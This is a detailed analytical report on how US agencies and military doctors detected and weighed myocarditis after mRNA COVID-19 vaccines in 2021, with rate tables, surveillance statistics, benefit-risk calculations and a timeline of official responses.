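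All 23 patients were men, aged 20 to 51, with a median age of 25. All had marked chest pain within four days of a dose and high blood levels of troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle. Eight had a heart scan during the acute illness, and all the scans were consistent with the diagnosis. Tests for infections, blocked arteries and autoimmune disease found no other cause.

Twenty of the men fell ill after a second dose. The other three had received only one dose but had had COVID-19 more than two months earlier, NTD reported. The researchers inferred that earlier exposure to either a vaccine or the virus had primed the immune system. *DoD Confirms*, another Military.com article, reported that symptoms cleared within a week in 16 of the men, while the other seven still had chest pain when the paper came out.

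Some news reports gave 19 second-dose cases and others gave 20. There were 20 in total, but one of the men had retired from the military. The researchers compared the cases with 436,000 second doses given to men still serving, so the correct number for that comparison is 19, which Stars and Stripes' *Heart problems higher than expected among male troops after COVID vaccines* (2021) used. *DoD Confirms* compared all 20 cases with the 436,000 doses, which included the retired man's case but not his dose.

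The choice of denominator matters far more than the one case:

| mRNA doses counted, January to April 2021 | Doses | Cases | Cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doses the military gave | 2.8 million | 23 | 8 |
| Second doses | 1,065,000 | 20 | 19 |
| Second doses to serving members | 544,000 | 19 | 35 |
| Second doses to serving men | 436,000 | 19 | 44 |

From general population rates, the researchers expected between zero and eight cases among the 436,000 men. Even if eight were expected, 19 or more would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Eight also looks too high. At 14 cases per 100,000 people a year, the top of the National Academies' range, 436,000 men would have 0.7 cases in the four days after a dose, which is when all of these men fell ill. Young men have a higher background rate than most people, but tripling the rate would still give only two cases.

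Finding 19 cases when eight were expected is strong evidence of an excess, but a case series cannot measure risk properly because it starts with people who are already ill. The researchers included men who sought care for chest pain after vaccination and were then diagnosed with myocarditis. They did not search for the illness in unvaccinated servicemen over the same months, so their expected count had to come from the general population, where doctors miss many mild cases. A military doctor who suspects the vaccine will order a troponin test that another doctor might not. If this extra testing raised the number of diagnoses 2.4 times, it would explain the whole excess.

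Extra testing does less to explain why the cases were concentrated after second doses. Second doses made up only 38% of the military's mRNA doses, but 20 of the 23 cases followed one. If a case were equally likely after any dose, the chance of 20 or more following a second dose would be about two in a million. Second doses caused more fever and other general reactions in the trials, so more men may have seen a doctor after them, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

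The series could also have undercounted cases, because men with mild pain may never have sought care. Sixteen of the men had received Moderna's vaccine and seven Pfizer's, but comparing the two vaccines' risks would require knowing how many doses of each were given.

The military's rate stayed about the same after the cases became public. It was 8 per million doses at the end of April and about 7 per million by 11 June, when the military had recorded 30 cases after 4.1 million doses. If publicity had been leading to more diagnoses, the rate should have risen.

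### Why military doctors noticed first

Serving men received 41% of the military's second doses, while the civilian programme had begun with much older people. By 25 February the military had fully vaccinated 374,001 people, according to DVIDS, its media service. If 41% of them were serving men, about 153,000 men had received both doses, which would have produced about seven cases at the rate in the case series. That fits Ryan's recollection that the first few cases appeared in February. By April the military had fully vaccinated 459,921 troops, according to The Hill's *Nearly a third of service members given COVID-19 vaccine*.

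Military doctors can refer patients with suspected vaccine reactions to specialists at the Defense Health Agency. Without these referrals, doctors seeing one case at a time would have little reason to connect seven cases scattered across the military's more than 300 medical facilities. The National Academies credit the first US detection to the referrals, together with reports to VAERS.

A civilian hospital would usually see only its own patients, so a few cases spread among several cardiologists could easily pass for coincidence. CIDRAP's *Myocarditis detailed in 30 patients after mRNA COVID vaccines* describes a companion report from Duke University Medical Center in North Carolina. The hospital had identified four cases, while an estimated 560,000 people in the six surrounding counties had received two doses.

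Military doctors had also seen a vaccine inflame the heart before. In a campaign that began in December 2002, the US vaccinated troops and some civilian health workers against smallpox in case of a bioterrorist attack. *Rare Heterogeneous Adverse Events Associated with mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccines* summarises an early report of 18 cases of myopericarditis among 230,734 vaccinated service members, 3.6 times the expected rate. All 18 were men, with a mean age of 26.5, and they fell ill 7 to 19 days after vaccination.

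Reports from earlier mass smallpox vaccination programmes had not described heart inflammation, according to *Myocarditis and pericarditis recovery following smallpox vaccine 2002–2016*. It may have gone unrecognised, because the measured rate depends heavily on how hard doctors look for it. The 18 early cases were about 8 per 100,000 people vaccinated, and a later military rate was 16 per 100,000. Researchers who gave every volunteer heart tracings and blood tests found rates between 78 and 346 per 100,000.

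A Defense Department spokesman, Peter Graves, said this experience was why doctors had considered heart tests for fit young people with chest pain. The explanation is plausible, but it somewhat weakens the case series, since doctors who know what to look for will find cases that doctors treating the general population miss. The two illnesses may not share a mechanism. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported in June 2021 that the condition after mRNA vaccines did not resemble the one after smallpox vaccination, so doctors may have correctly suspected the heart because of a precedent that was only superficially similar.

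Early detection of the cases did not lead to an early national warning. On 27 April, more than two months after the first cases appeared, Walensky said that the CDC had not seen the military's reports earlier, although it had since received them. VAERS seems to have held at least five reports of military patients, the first from 3 February, so the CDC may have had a few of the cases without knowing they were part of a cluster.

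VaST first discussed myocarditis in April, when it saw the military, VAERS and Israeli data together. *Overview of U.S. COVID-19 vaccine safety surveillance systems* (2024) presents the episode as a model of how several systems can rapidly detect and verify a harm. The systems' data did support one another once VaST saw them together, but until then the military's specialists and Israel's health ministry had the most informative cases.

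### Six clots and a pause

While the CDC was reporting no signal for myocarditis, it responded within a day to reports of another harm. On 12 April 2021, VaST reviewed six reports of blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, combined with low platelet counts, after the Janssen vaccine. Doctors do not expect this combination, because platelets help blood to clot. On 13 April, 45 days after the vaccine was authorised, the CDC and FDA (2021) recommended that clinics pause its use while the agencies investigated.

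All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 who fell ill 6 to 13 days after vaccination. The agencies said that Americans had received more than 6.8 million Janssen doses by 12 April. Markowitz and colleagues give 5.9 million for the same six cases, perhaps because they used an earlier cut-off date. The larger number is the better estimate of doses given by the time the agencies acted, but both figures give a rate of about one case per million doses.

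That was about one-fiftieth of the myocarditis rate in young servicemen after a second dose, for which nobody paused anything.

Much of the reason is the background rate, which is close to zero for this combination of clots and low platelets. VAERS later recorded 0.008 cases per million doses after mRNA vaccines. If that approximates the background rate, about 0.05 reports would be expected by coincidence among 6.8 million doses. The agencies did not have that figure in April, but even at ten times the rate, the chance of six or more reports would have been less than one in 40,000. Under-reporting also matters less here, because it cannot account for six cases when almost none were expected.

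Such a calculation can mislead if someone picks the illness after seeing the cases, because among millions of people a few will always have some odd combination of diagnoses that looks nearly impossible in hindsight. Here the agencies were testing a specific suspicion. In March, European doctors had already described the same combination in people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, which also uses a modified virus, and the American cases were clinically similar.

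There had also been an early sign in the Janssen trials, where one person developed a clot with low platelets after vaccination. At the rate later found in VAERS, 3.83 cases per million doses, only 0.08 cases would be expected among 20,000 vaccinated people. As with RotaShield, a real harm seems to have shown up in the trial largely by luck.

The clots were dangerous, and the agencies warned that heparin, the anti-clotting drug doctors normally give, might harm these patients. Telling every emergency department about the problem could save lives even if the vaccine turned out not to be the cause. The Hospitalist reported that Janet Woodcock, the acting head of the FDA, said it had been clear that the agencies needed to alert the public, and that the pause would give doctors time to learn how to respond. Most of the military's myocarditis patients, by contrast, recovered within a week with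 brief supportive care.

Stopping the Janssen vaccine also reduced protection only slightly, because it made up about 3% of the doses Americans had received and most people could get an mRNA vaccine instead. Pausing the mRNA vaccines would have halted nearly the whole programme in the middle of a pandemic.

The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April, after ten days, and added a warning about the clots. The risk turned out to be 3.83 cases per million doses, about four times as high as the first six cases had suggested. At that rate, the 6.8 million doses given before the pause would lead to about 26 reported cases. Some of those people had probably not yet fallen ill on 13 April, because symptoms took one to two weeks to appear, and doctors who had not heard of the syndrome may have failed to report others.

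ACIP met again about the clots in December 2021 and recommended the mRNA vaccines over Janssen's. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the Janssen vaccine to adults who could not get another COVID-19 vaccine or would otherwise go unvaccinated.

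## How the Vaccine Safety Datalink and US regulators handled myocarditis, May to July 2021

Between 14 December 2020 and 26 June 2021, members of the VSD's health plans received 11.8 million doses of the two mRNA vaccines, and the weekly test for myocarditis never produced a signal. But members aged 12 to 39 developed heart inflammation at almost ten times the comparison rate in the week after a dose. Analysts examined younger members separately only after VAERS reports had drawn attention to that group.

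### The weekly test

*Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2021) describes how analysts monitored 23 serious outcomes among 10.2 million members of eight health plans, using data updated every week. They tested 19 of the outcomes for signals and described the other four, including anaphylaxis, without testing them. Myocarditis and pericarditis counted as a single outcome.

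The test compared members 1 to 21 days after either dose with members who, on the same calendar day, were 22 to 42 days past their most recent dose, so a wave of infections would affect both groups alike. The analysts also adjusted for age, sex, race and ethnicity, and health plan.

Under this design, newly eligible people took weeks to enter the comparison group. Members who kept to Pfizer's schedule had a second dose three weeks after the first, and that dose started a new risk window. They could join the comparison group only 22 days after the second dose, about six weeks after the first. The FDA extended its authorisation of the Pfizer vaccine to ages 12 to 15 on 10 May, so hardly any of these children could serve as comparators before late June.

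A signal required a one-sided P value below .0048. The P value is the probability of an excess at least as large as the one observed if the vaccine has no effect. The analysts chose this threshold to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over two years of weekly tests. Because each week's data included all the earlier weeks' data, the result changed little from one week to the next, and the threshold could be about ten times looser than 104 independent tests would require. The 5% limit applied to each outcome separately, so with 19 outcomes the analysts could expect up to about one false alarm in two years.

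By 26 June there were 87 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis in the risk window and 39 in the comparison period. The difference was mainly because members had spent more time in the risk window. Members who received two doses had two risk windows but usually only one comparison period, and recently vaccinated members had not yet reached the comparison period. After adjustment, the rate ratio was 1.18 with a one-sided P value of .25, so chance alone would produce an excess at least that large about one time in four.

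The ratio had risen from 0.94 in data to 29 May to 1.07 in data to 12 June. Shimabukuro (2021) presented the first figure to the FDA's advisers in a CDC presentation, *COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Updates*, and Shimabukuro (2021) presented the second to ACIP two weeks later in *COVID-19 Vaccine safety updates*. The rise is consistent with more young people receiving second doses, but it is small enough to be chance.

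### How a broad age range and a long window diluted the excess

The minutes of the June meeting, CDC's *Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* (2021), record that VSD analysts looked at ages 12 to 39 separately because of what they had seen in VAERS. They also read medical charts to confirm the cases and repeated the comparison with a one-week risk window. The last column of the table divides the number of cases by the rate ratio to give the number expected if the vaccines had no effect.

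| VSD analysis | Data to | Cases in risk window | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 12 to 39, one week, confirmed by chart | 5 June | 22 | 10.0 (2.9 to 46.5) | 2.2 |
| Ages 12 to 39, three weeks, confirmed by chart | 5 June | 26 | 3.5 (1.1 to 15.0) | 7.4 |
| All ages, three weeks, diagnosis codes | 12 June | 75 | 1.07 (0.70 to 1.67) | 70 |

In the one-week analysis, the vaccines appear to have caused about 20 of the 22 cases. Lengthening the window to three weeks triples the expected count but adds almost no cases caused by the vaccines, because nearly all of those begin within a few days of vaccination. So the rate ratio falls from 10 to 3.5.

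Including members over 40 adds many more background cases. People aged 12 to 39 had received 3.4 million doses by 5 June, a little over a third of the VSD's total. If the vaccines caused 20 of the 75 cases in the all-ages test and the other 55 were coincidental, the true rate ratio would be about 1.36. The analysts' estimate was lower, at 1.07, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

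Judging from the width of the confidence interval, the estimated ratio had to reach about 1.8 to produce a signal. With a true ratio of 1.36, that would have happened only about one time in nine, partly because the comparison group's rate came from a few dozen cases. If analysts had known the background rate exactly, 20 cases more than the expected 55 would have just crossed the signal threshold.

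Restricting the age range alone would not have been enough either. The rate ratio of 3.5 was statistically significant by the usual 5% standard, but its confidence interval implies a one-sided P value of about .02, well above the threshold of .0048. A shorter window would have helped more. With all ages included and a one-week window, there would have been the same 20 extra cases and about 18 coincidental ones, for a rate ratio of about 2.1. By a rough calculation, that would have crossed the threshold about two times in three. Restricting the age range and shortening the window together gives a result that crosses it easily.

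The analysts had good reasons not to start with narrow tests. They used the same three-week window for nineteen outcomes, some of which, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, can take weeks to appear. Testing each outcome in several age groups and windows would have required a stricter threshold or produced more false alarms. But it was known before the pandemic that myocarditis was more common in young men, and the smallpox vaccine had caused it in young soldiers, so the analysts had grounds to single out young men in advance.

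Another method did not require analysts to choose a time window in advance. They searched the first 56 days after vaccination for clusters of confirmed cases in people aged 12 to 39, trying every window from 1 to 28 days long. The strongest clusters were in days 0 to 5, 0 to 3 and 0 to 6, each with a P value below one in a million. Twenty-nine cases began within 21 days of a dose, and three began in the following three weeks. The scan needs no comparison group, so it can include newly eligible teenagers immediately, but it would also detect a cluster that arose because doctors were more alert to heart trouble just after vaccination.

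Using data to 26 June, *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* reported a rate ratio for myocarditis of 9.83 among people aged 12 to 39 in days 0 to 7 after vaccination, an excess of 6.3 cases per million doses. The abstract omits this result and states that no outcome met the requirement for a signal, although myocarditis was the only serious harm other than anaphylaxis that the VSD had found after mRNA vaccination.

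The rate of 6.3 per million averages groups with very different risks. In data to 5 June, the rate based on diagnosis codes was 32.0 cases per million second doses in males aged 12 to 39 (20.1 to 48.5), compared with 4.7 in females. The male rate after first doses was also 4.7.

Splitting the data further gave unstable results. For ages 16 to 39, the analysis to 29 May produced a three-week rate ratio of 4.07 for Moderna's vaccine and 0.49 for Pfizer's. The Pfizer ratio, based on eight cases, would suggest that the vaccine protected the heart. A week later, after chart review and with a one-week window, the ratio after Pfizer second doses was 6.0 (1.1 to 53.6).

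### From 17 May to the FDA's warning

VaST discussed myocarditis on 17 May with data from the military, VAERS and the VSD. According to CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (2021), it concluded that there had been relatively few reports, and that rates after vaccination in the CDC's systems had not differed from the expected baseline. But the cases were mostly in adolescents and young adults, occurred more often in males and after the second dose, and usually began within four days of vaccination. VaST thought this pattern was reason enough to inform doctors.

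A week later, VAERS had more reports than expected among people aged 16 to 24 in the 30 days after a second dose, while VSD data still showed no difference from the expected number, according to CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (2021) for 24 May. The excess appeared first in VAERS, a passive system that covered the whole country and whose reports the CDC had broken down by age.

Within days the CDC posted information about myocarditis for the public and guidance for doctors on recognising, treating and reporting it. This was arguably the first official action, though it did not change the advice on who should be vaccinated.

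VAERS had 45 reports of myocarditis in late April and 1,226 reports of myocarditis or pericarditis by 11 June. Second doses for teenagers account for some of the increase, and publicity probably accounts for more. But Shimabukuro showed ACIP that the counts for boys and young men were far too high for publicity to explain. For cases in the week after a second dose, VAERS had 128 reports for males aged 12 to 17, compared with 0 to 4 expected, and 219 for men aged 18 to 24, compared with 1 to 8 expected. These counts are 32 and 27 times the top of the expected ranges.

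CDC staff compared the VAERS and VSD rates by eye and concluded that VAERS was probably capturing most cases. Combining the age groups supports that conclusion. For males aged 12 to 39, VAERS had 505 reports within three weeks of 18.3 million second doses, or 27.6 per million, compared with 32.0 per million in the VSD. These rates imply that VAERS received about 86% of cases, although the VSD rate was based on only 22 cases. VAERS had received about 47% of cases in the RotaShield episode.

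ACIP postponed a meeting planned for Friday 18 June because Juneteenth had just become a federal holiday. Americans were then receiving about a million mRNA doses a day. At the emergency meeting on 23 June, VaST said the data suggested a "likely association" between mRNA vaccines and myocarditis in adolescents and young adults. ACIP took no vote, and the CDC continued to recommend vaccination for everyone aged 12 and over. On 25 June the FDA added a warning to the fact sheets for both vaccines, according to CDC slides from August.

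The FDA was also monitoring insurance claims, but little of that work appears in the record of these decisions. In its two May reports, VaST mentioned VAERS, the VSD, the military and Veterans Affairs, but gave no result from the claims data. The rates that CDC staff presented to ACIP in June came from VAERS and the VSD.

### Weighing myocarditis against COVID-19

ACIP kept its recommendation on the basis of a calculation published on 9 July in *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021). CDC staff estimated the amount of COVID-19 that full vaccination would prevent over 120 days for each million second doses. They assumed that two doses were 95% effective and that infections and hospital admissions would continue at the rates of late May. To estimate the harm, they used the myocarditis cases reported to VAERS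 within a week of a second dose.

| Per million second doses | COVID-19 cases prevented | Hospital admissions prevented | Intensive care admissions prevented | Deaths prevented | Myocarditis cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Males 12 to 17 | 5,700 | 215 | 71 | 2 | 56 to 69 |
| Males 18 to 24 | 12,100 | 530 | 127 | 3 | 45 to 56 |
| Males 25 to 29 | 15,200 | 936 | 215 | 13 | 15 to 18 |
| Males 30 and over | 15,300 | 4,598 | 1,242 | 700 | 3 to 4 |
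| Females 12 to 17 | 8,500 | 183 | 38 | 1 | 8 to 10 |

Vaccination would prevent between three and four hospital admissions for each case of myocarditis among boys aged 12 to 17, and more than a thousand among men over 30. The ratio for men over 30 is so high that no reasonable change in the assumptions could reverse the result.

A hospital admission for COVID-19 and a case of myocarditis are different harms, but they can reasonably be compared. CDC doctors had reviewed 484 VAERS reports in people under 30, of which 323 met the case definition and 148 were still under review. Of the 323 patients, 309 went to hospital and none had died. The illness was usually short, with a median hospital stay of one day in the VSD. A third of the COVID-19 admissions counted for boys in the calculation involved intensive care. Nobody yet knew the long-term effects of myocarditis after vaccination, and doctors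 were telling patients to avoid competitive sport for three to six months.

The benefits of vaccination depended heavily on how much virus was circulating. New cases had fallen from about 250,000 a day in December to about 13,000 in June. If they had fallen by about another two-thirds and stayed at that level, vaccinating boys would have caused about as many hospital admissions as it prevented. CDC staff acknowledged that the balance could shift in either direction, and showed projections in which low vaccination rates and more transmissible variants made cases rise again. Cases did rise that summer.

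A more serious weakness is that the calculation compared two doses with none. Most of the myocarditis followed the second dose, while the first dose already gave some protection. If one dose prevented 70% of hospital admissions, the second would have prevented about 57 admissions per million boys instead of 215, and 57 is close to the number of myocarditis cases it caused. The 70% is only an illustration, and it was uncertain how well one dose would protect over time or against the Delta variant. But the published analysis did not evaluate giving boys one dose or delaying the second, which were real alternatives.

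It did not compare the two vaccines either. Among people aged 12 to 39 in the VSD, there were 19.8 confirmed cases per million second doses of Moderna's vaccine (9.9 to 35.5) and 8.0 per million of Pfizer's (3.2 to 16.5). The intervals overlap, so the evidence for preferring Pfizer's in young men was suggestive at most. Those under 18 had no choice between the two, because only Pfizer's was authorised for them.

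The averages also hide differences in benefit. A healthy boy who had already had COVID-19 stood to gain less from vaccination than one with a chronic illness and no immunity. Some of the admissions may not have been caused by COVID-19. In the calculation, vaccination prevented about twice as many admissions among women aged 18 to 24 as among men of the same age (1,127 compared with 530), but fewer intensive care stays (93 compared with 127). That pattern could arise if many of the women were in hospital to give birth and happened to test positive.

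Other omissions made the benefits of vaccination look smaller than they were. The analysis counted only reported cases, which were a fraction of all infections, and left out lasting symptoms and any reduction in spread to other people. It also left out a severe inflammatory syndrome that follows about one in 3,200 infections in young people, but including it would have changed little. Preventing 5,700 infections would prevent about two cases of the syndrome. Even if there were several times as many infections as reported cases, the number of syndrome cases prevented would remain well below the 56 to 69 cases of myocarditis.

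Gargano and colleagues reported ACIP's conclusion that the benefits "clearly outweigh the risks in all populations". This was well supported for adults over 25 and for girls and women. For teenage boys, the figures supported two doses over none at the infection rates of late May, by a margin that depended on the course of the epidemic. *Myocarditis With COVID-19 mRNA Vaccines*, a review in *Circulation* by Bozkurt, Kamat and Hotez (2021), also found that the benefits outweighed the risks for every age and sex. It took its rates of myocarditis after vaccination largely from the CDC, so it adds little independent support.

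### Doses and excess cases by 25 June

Americans had received about 296 million mRNA doses by 11 June, and 318 million doses of all COVID-19 vaccines by 21 June. If Janssen's vaccine still made up about 3% of the total, they had received roughly 313 million mRNA doses by 25 June, when the FDA added its warning, 193 days after the first dose. If the CDC's late-May guidance is counted as the first action instead, fewer mRNA doses had been given before it, but probably at least 250 million.

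Males aged 12 to 29, the group at highest risk, had received 10 million second doses by 11 June, only about 3% of all mRNA doses.

The VSD's excess rate gives an estimate of how many people the vaccines had harmed by 25 June. People aged 12 to 39 had received 91 million doses nationwide by 11 June. If half of the roughly 17 million doses given over the next two weeks went to this age group, its total by 25 June was about 100 million. At 6.3 extra cases per million doses, those doses caused about 630 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis, including a few that had not yet begun.

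This estimate assumes that the VSD's members were typical of Americans their age. Their mix of doses was similar, with second doses making up 45% of the total by early June, compared with 43% nationally. The excess rate came from only about 30 cases, so it could be a third too high or too low. The estimate also assumes no excess over age 40, which is not quite right. VAERS had 34 reports in men aged 40 to 49 in the week after a second dose, compared with 2 to 16 expected.

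VAERS gives a second estimate that does not use the VSD's rate:

| Ages 12 to 39, to 11 June | Doses | Reports within a week | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males, first dose | 24.5 million | 96 | 5 to 47 |
| Males, second dose | 18.3 million | 467 | 4 to 35 |
| Females, first dose | 27.3 million | 19 | 3 to 31 |
| Females, second dose | 20.9 million | 60 | 3 to 31 |

The 642 reports exceed the expected total by about 500 to 630. Scaling this excess up to 100 million doses gives 550 to 690 excess cases by 25 June, close to the VSD estimate. Chart review would have ruled out some reports, but VAERS also missed some cases, so the two errors partly cancel. Nearly three-quarters of the reports followed second doses in males, which made up a fifth of the doses in the table.

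## How large the myocarditis risk was, and whether the warning came late

Health plan data available in June 2021 suggested that the mRNA vaccines had caused about 600 cases of heart inflammation in Americans aged 12 to 39. Later data from the same plans imply more than twice as many.

### The risk by age, sex, dose and vaccine

*Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination Among Children and Younger Adults* (Goddard, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) counted cases in VSD members aged 5 to 39 in days 0 to 7 after a dose, with data up to the summer of 2022. Specialists reviewed the medical records of every possible case and confirmed 18 after 3.6 million first doses (about 5 per million), 119 after 3.4 million second doses (about 35 per million) and 39 after 1.8 million first boosters (about 21 per million).

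Boys and young men had most of the cases. Their rates after a second dose were:

| Males, by age | Pfizer, cases per million second doses (95% confidence interval) | Moderna, cases per million second doses (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 11 | 14.4 (3.0 to 42.2) | not authorised |
| 12 to 15 | 150.5 (102.3 to 213.6) | not authorised |
| 16 to 17 | 137.1 (75.0 to 230.1) | not authorised |
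| 18 to 29 | 81.4 (53.6 to 118.4) | 97.0 (58.4 to 151.5) |
| 30 to 39 | 14.6 (4.8 to 34.2) | 36.9 (15.9 to 72.8) |

The highest of these rates is about one case per 6,600 doses. The rate was 24.5 per million among girls aged 12 to 15 and below 10 in every older group of women. The rate after a Pfizer booster in boys aged 16 to 17 was higher than any of these, at 188 per million, but it is based on nine cases and has an interval of 86 to 357.

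*SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Myocarditis in a Nordic Cohort Study* (Karlstad, Hovi and colleagues, 2022) used linked national registers for 23.1 million residents of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden to compare the rate of hospital admission for myocarditis in the 28 days after a dose with the rate in unvaccinated people. In males aged 16 to 24, a second dose caused an estimated 55 extra cases per million (37 to 74) with Pfizer's vaccine, 184 (91 to 277) with Moderna's, and 275 (144 to 406) when Moderna's followed a first dose of Pfizer's. Among all males aged 12 and over, the estimated excess after a second Pfizer dose was 7 per million.

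The two studies differ on how much riskier Moderna's vaccine was than Pfizer's. The Nordic excess in young men was more than three times as high after Moderna as after Pfizer, while in the VSD the rates for men aged 18 to 29 were close. Both comparisons involve few cases, 15 after two Moderna doses in the Nordic group and 19 in the VSD, and the two studies' intervals for Moderna overlap widely. A difference is plausible because each of Moderna's first two doses contained 100 micrograms of vaccine, compared with 30 in each of Pfizer's.

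The risk appears to have fallen since. In June 2025 the FDA had both companies expand the myocarditis warning on their labels. The new labels listed a rate of about 27 cases per million doses of the 2023–24 vaccines in males aged 12 to 24. By then most recipients were getting a single dose long after their previous one.

### Why the first figures were lower

In June 2021 the VSD estimated 6.3 excess cases per million doses among people aged 12 to 39. The later rate for boys aged 12 to 15 is 24 times as high, mainly because it leaves out everyone at lower risk. Goddard's counts for ages 12 to 39, pooled across both sexes and both doses, give about 22 per million.

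That is still more than three times the early figure, and the mix of people explains only part of the gap. Few boys aged 12 to 15 had received a second dose by June 2021, so a fairer comparison omits them. Among males aged 16 to 39, the later rate after a second dose was about 61 per million. In early June 2021, the rate for males aged 12 to 39 was 32.0 per million, with an upper limit of 48.5, even though it covered three weeks instead of one and included unconfirmed cases. The later rate is above that limit, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The early count may have missed cases because records for the latest weeks were still arriving and few doctors had been told to look for the condition before late May.

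The later rates change the estimate of how many people the vaccines had harmed. Applying those rates by sex and dose to the 91 million doses that Americans aged 12 to 39 had received by 11 June gives 1,500 to 1,800 cases within about a week of vaccination. About 160 of those would have occurred anyway at the Nordic background rates. If people vaccinated early faced the same risk as those vaccinated later, the vaccines had caused roughly 1,400 to 1,700 cases by that date.

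VAERS had 642 reports for the same people and period, or about two-fifths of the total. The June comparison, which implied that VAERS was receiving 86% of cases, used two incomplete counts. VAERS later partly caught up. A CDC analysis of VAERS reports found 106 cases per million second doses in males aged 16 to 17, compared with 137 in the VSD.

### Cases that the searches missed

Even the later VSD counts may be too low. Goddard and colleagues searched emergency department and hospital records for codes specific to myocarditis and pericarditis, and acknowledged that they would have missed patients who saw only an outpatient doctor or whose doctor entered a vaguer code such as chest pain.

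A wider search also picks up more people without the condition. Even with the specific codes, reviewers confirmed only 70% of the VSD's possible cases after the first two doses. *Cardiac Complications After SARS-CoV-2 Infection and mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination*, a study of records from 40 US health systems, relied on codes alone and found 220 cases per million second doses in males aged 12 to 17. Goddard's confirmed cases give 146 per million for the same ages. Adding back the cases that reviewers rejected (146 divided by 0.7) gives 209, so chart review could account for nearly all of the difference.

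Formal case definitions can also produce false positives. *Myocarditis after COVID-19 mRNA vaccination in Norway* checked coded cases nationwide against hospital records and found four patients who met the standard definition of myocarditis but had other conditions, including a stroke in one and a heart attack in another.

Neither problem is likely to change the order of magnitude of the risk for young men. The missing outpatient cases are probably the mildest, so counting them would raise the total number of cases more than the number of serious ones.

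### What happened to the patients

From August 2021, the CDC followed up people aged 12 to 29 whose myocarditis had been reported to VAERS. *Vaccine Risk Monitoring and Evaluation* (National Academies, 2025) summarises the results for 519 patients at least 90 days after their symptoms began. Their median age was 17, and 88% were male.

Doctors considered 81% of the patients recovered and had cleared 68% for all physical activity, but 26% were still taking daily medication related to the myocarditis. Of the follow-up heart scans, 54% showed some abnormality, though only 13% showed signs of active inflammation. Doctors may have ordered scans mainly for patients they were worried about, in which case these percentages would be too high for the whole group. Depression affected 46% of patients and pain 30%, but overall quality of life was similar to that of people surveyed before the pandemic.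 The survey had no comparison group of uninfected, unvaccinated teenagers from the same months, so it is unclear how much of the depression was related to the myocarditis.

Israeli results were similar. *The benefit of vaccination against COVID-19 outweighs the potential risk of myocarditis* summarises the 54 cases from the country's largest health organisation. Fifty-three were mild or moderate, and the other patient went into cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood. Heart function was normal in every patient whom doctors retested after discharge.

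In the 40 US health systems, heart complications in males aged 12 to 17 were 1.8 to 5.6 times as common after a recorded COVID-19 infection as after a second vaccine dose. The true ratio was probably lower, because mild infections often went unrecorded, while nearly all doses were recorded. For a particular boy, the comparison also depends on how likely he is to catch the virus and how much vaccination would reduce that chance.

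### February and March 2021

Critics argue that US agencies had enough evidence to warn the public by February or March 2021. The best source for testing this claim is a collection of more than 2,400 pages of subpoenaed government records. Ron Johnson, the Republican chairman of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, released them with an interim report by his majority staff (Office of Sen. Ron Johnson, *PSI Chairman Johnson Releases Report*, 2025).

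According to a staff report from the Office of Sen. Ron Johnson, CDC officials learned on 28 February that Israel was seeing a "large number of reports of myocarditis, particularly in young people" after the Pfizer vaccine. A US search of VAERS five days earlier had found only 27 cases.

The staff report also gives larger VAERS counts, of 28 cases in January and 64 in February, which come from the newspaper the *Epoch Times*, not the subpoenaed records. They are hard to reconcile with the 27 cases that officials found on 23 February. A later search may have picked up reports that arrived or were coded after that date, so the larger counts are poor evidence of what officials could see at the time.

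A narrower analysis might still have found an excess of cases. By 25 February the military alone had fully vaccinated about 150,000 serving men. At the later VSD rate, their second doses would have caused about nine cases. If two-fifths of those were reported to VAERS, it would have had about four reports, compared with less than one expected by coincidence. An analyst would have had to isolate reports of young men after second doses and know how many second doses young men had received. The officials who drafted the reply to Israel did not have that dose count.

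The evidence at the end of February did not establish a harm, but it justified getting Israel's data quickly and asking American doctors to look for cases, which would have taken little effort. Instead, officials drafted their reply on 9 and 10 March, and it is unclear whether they sent it. On 15 March Lauri Markowitz of the CDC, who co-led VaST, invited the Israeli ministry to present its safety data, and they settled on 5 April, five weeks after Israel's question. On 24 March she asked the ministry to concentrate on deaths after vaccination.

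### April 2021

The case for a warning was much stronger by mid-April. On 12 April Renata Engler, a consultant to the Defense Health Agency, told VaST that V-safe, the CDC's survey of vaccinated people, might miss heart problems. According to the CDC's notes, the Defense Health Agency thought that heart symptoms after vaccination were very likely a form of myocarditis.

Three days later VaST's members received tables showing 97 VAERS reports of heart inflammation after the mRNA vaccines, with no rates above background. These tables are the main support for the argument that the reports were few and within the expected range. As in February, though, under-reporting could have hidden an excess. VaST also suggested in its draft notes from 17 May that some systems had no signal because few young people had yet had a second dose.

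On 19 April Tom Shimabukuro, who led the CDC's vaccine safety team, wrote to colleagues that the military and Israel "think they have a signal". He warned that the military's figures might be biased because its doctors were looking harder for cases, and noted that four US systems had found nothing. His doubt was reasonable, but it did not explain why cases clustered after second doses.

The military's data were already difficult to put down to chance. A table prepared for VaST's meeting on 17 May, with cases only up to 3 April, listed 19 after a second dose when between one and nine were expected. Even if nine were expected, 19 or more would occur by chance about one time in 400. (The count of vaccinated people stopped two weeks before the count of cases, so the expected range was somewhat too low.)

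The CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, told reporters on 27 April that the agency had seen no signal. By then, her vaccine safety lead had known for at least eight days that two other organisations believed they had seen one. Her statement was accurate about the CDC's own systems, but it left out the most informative evidence.

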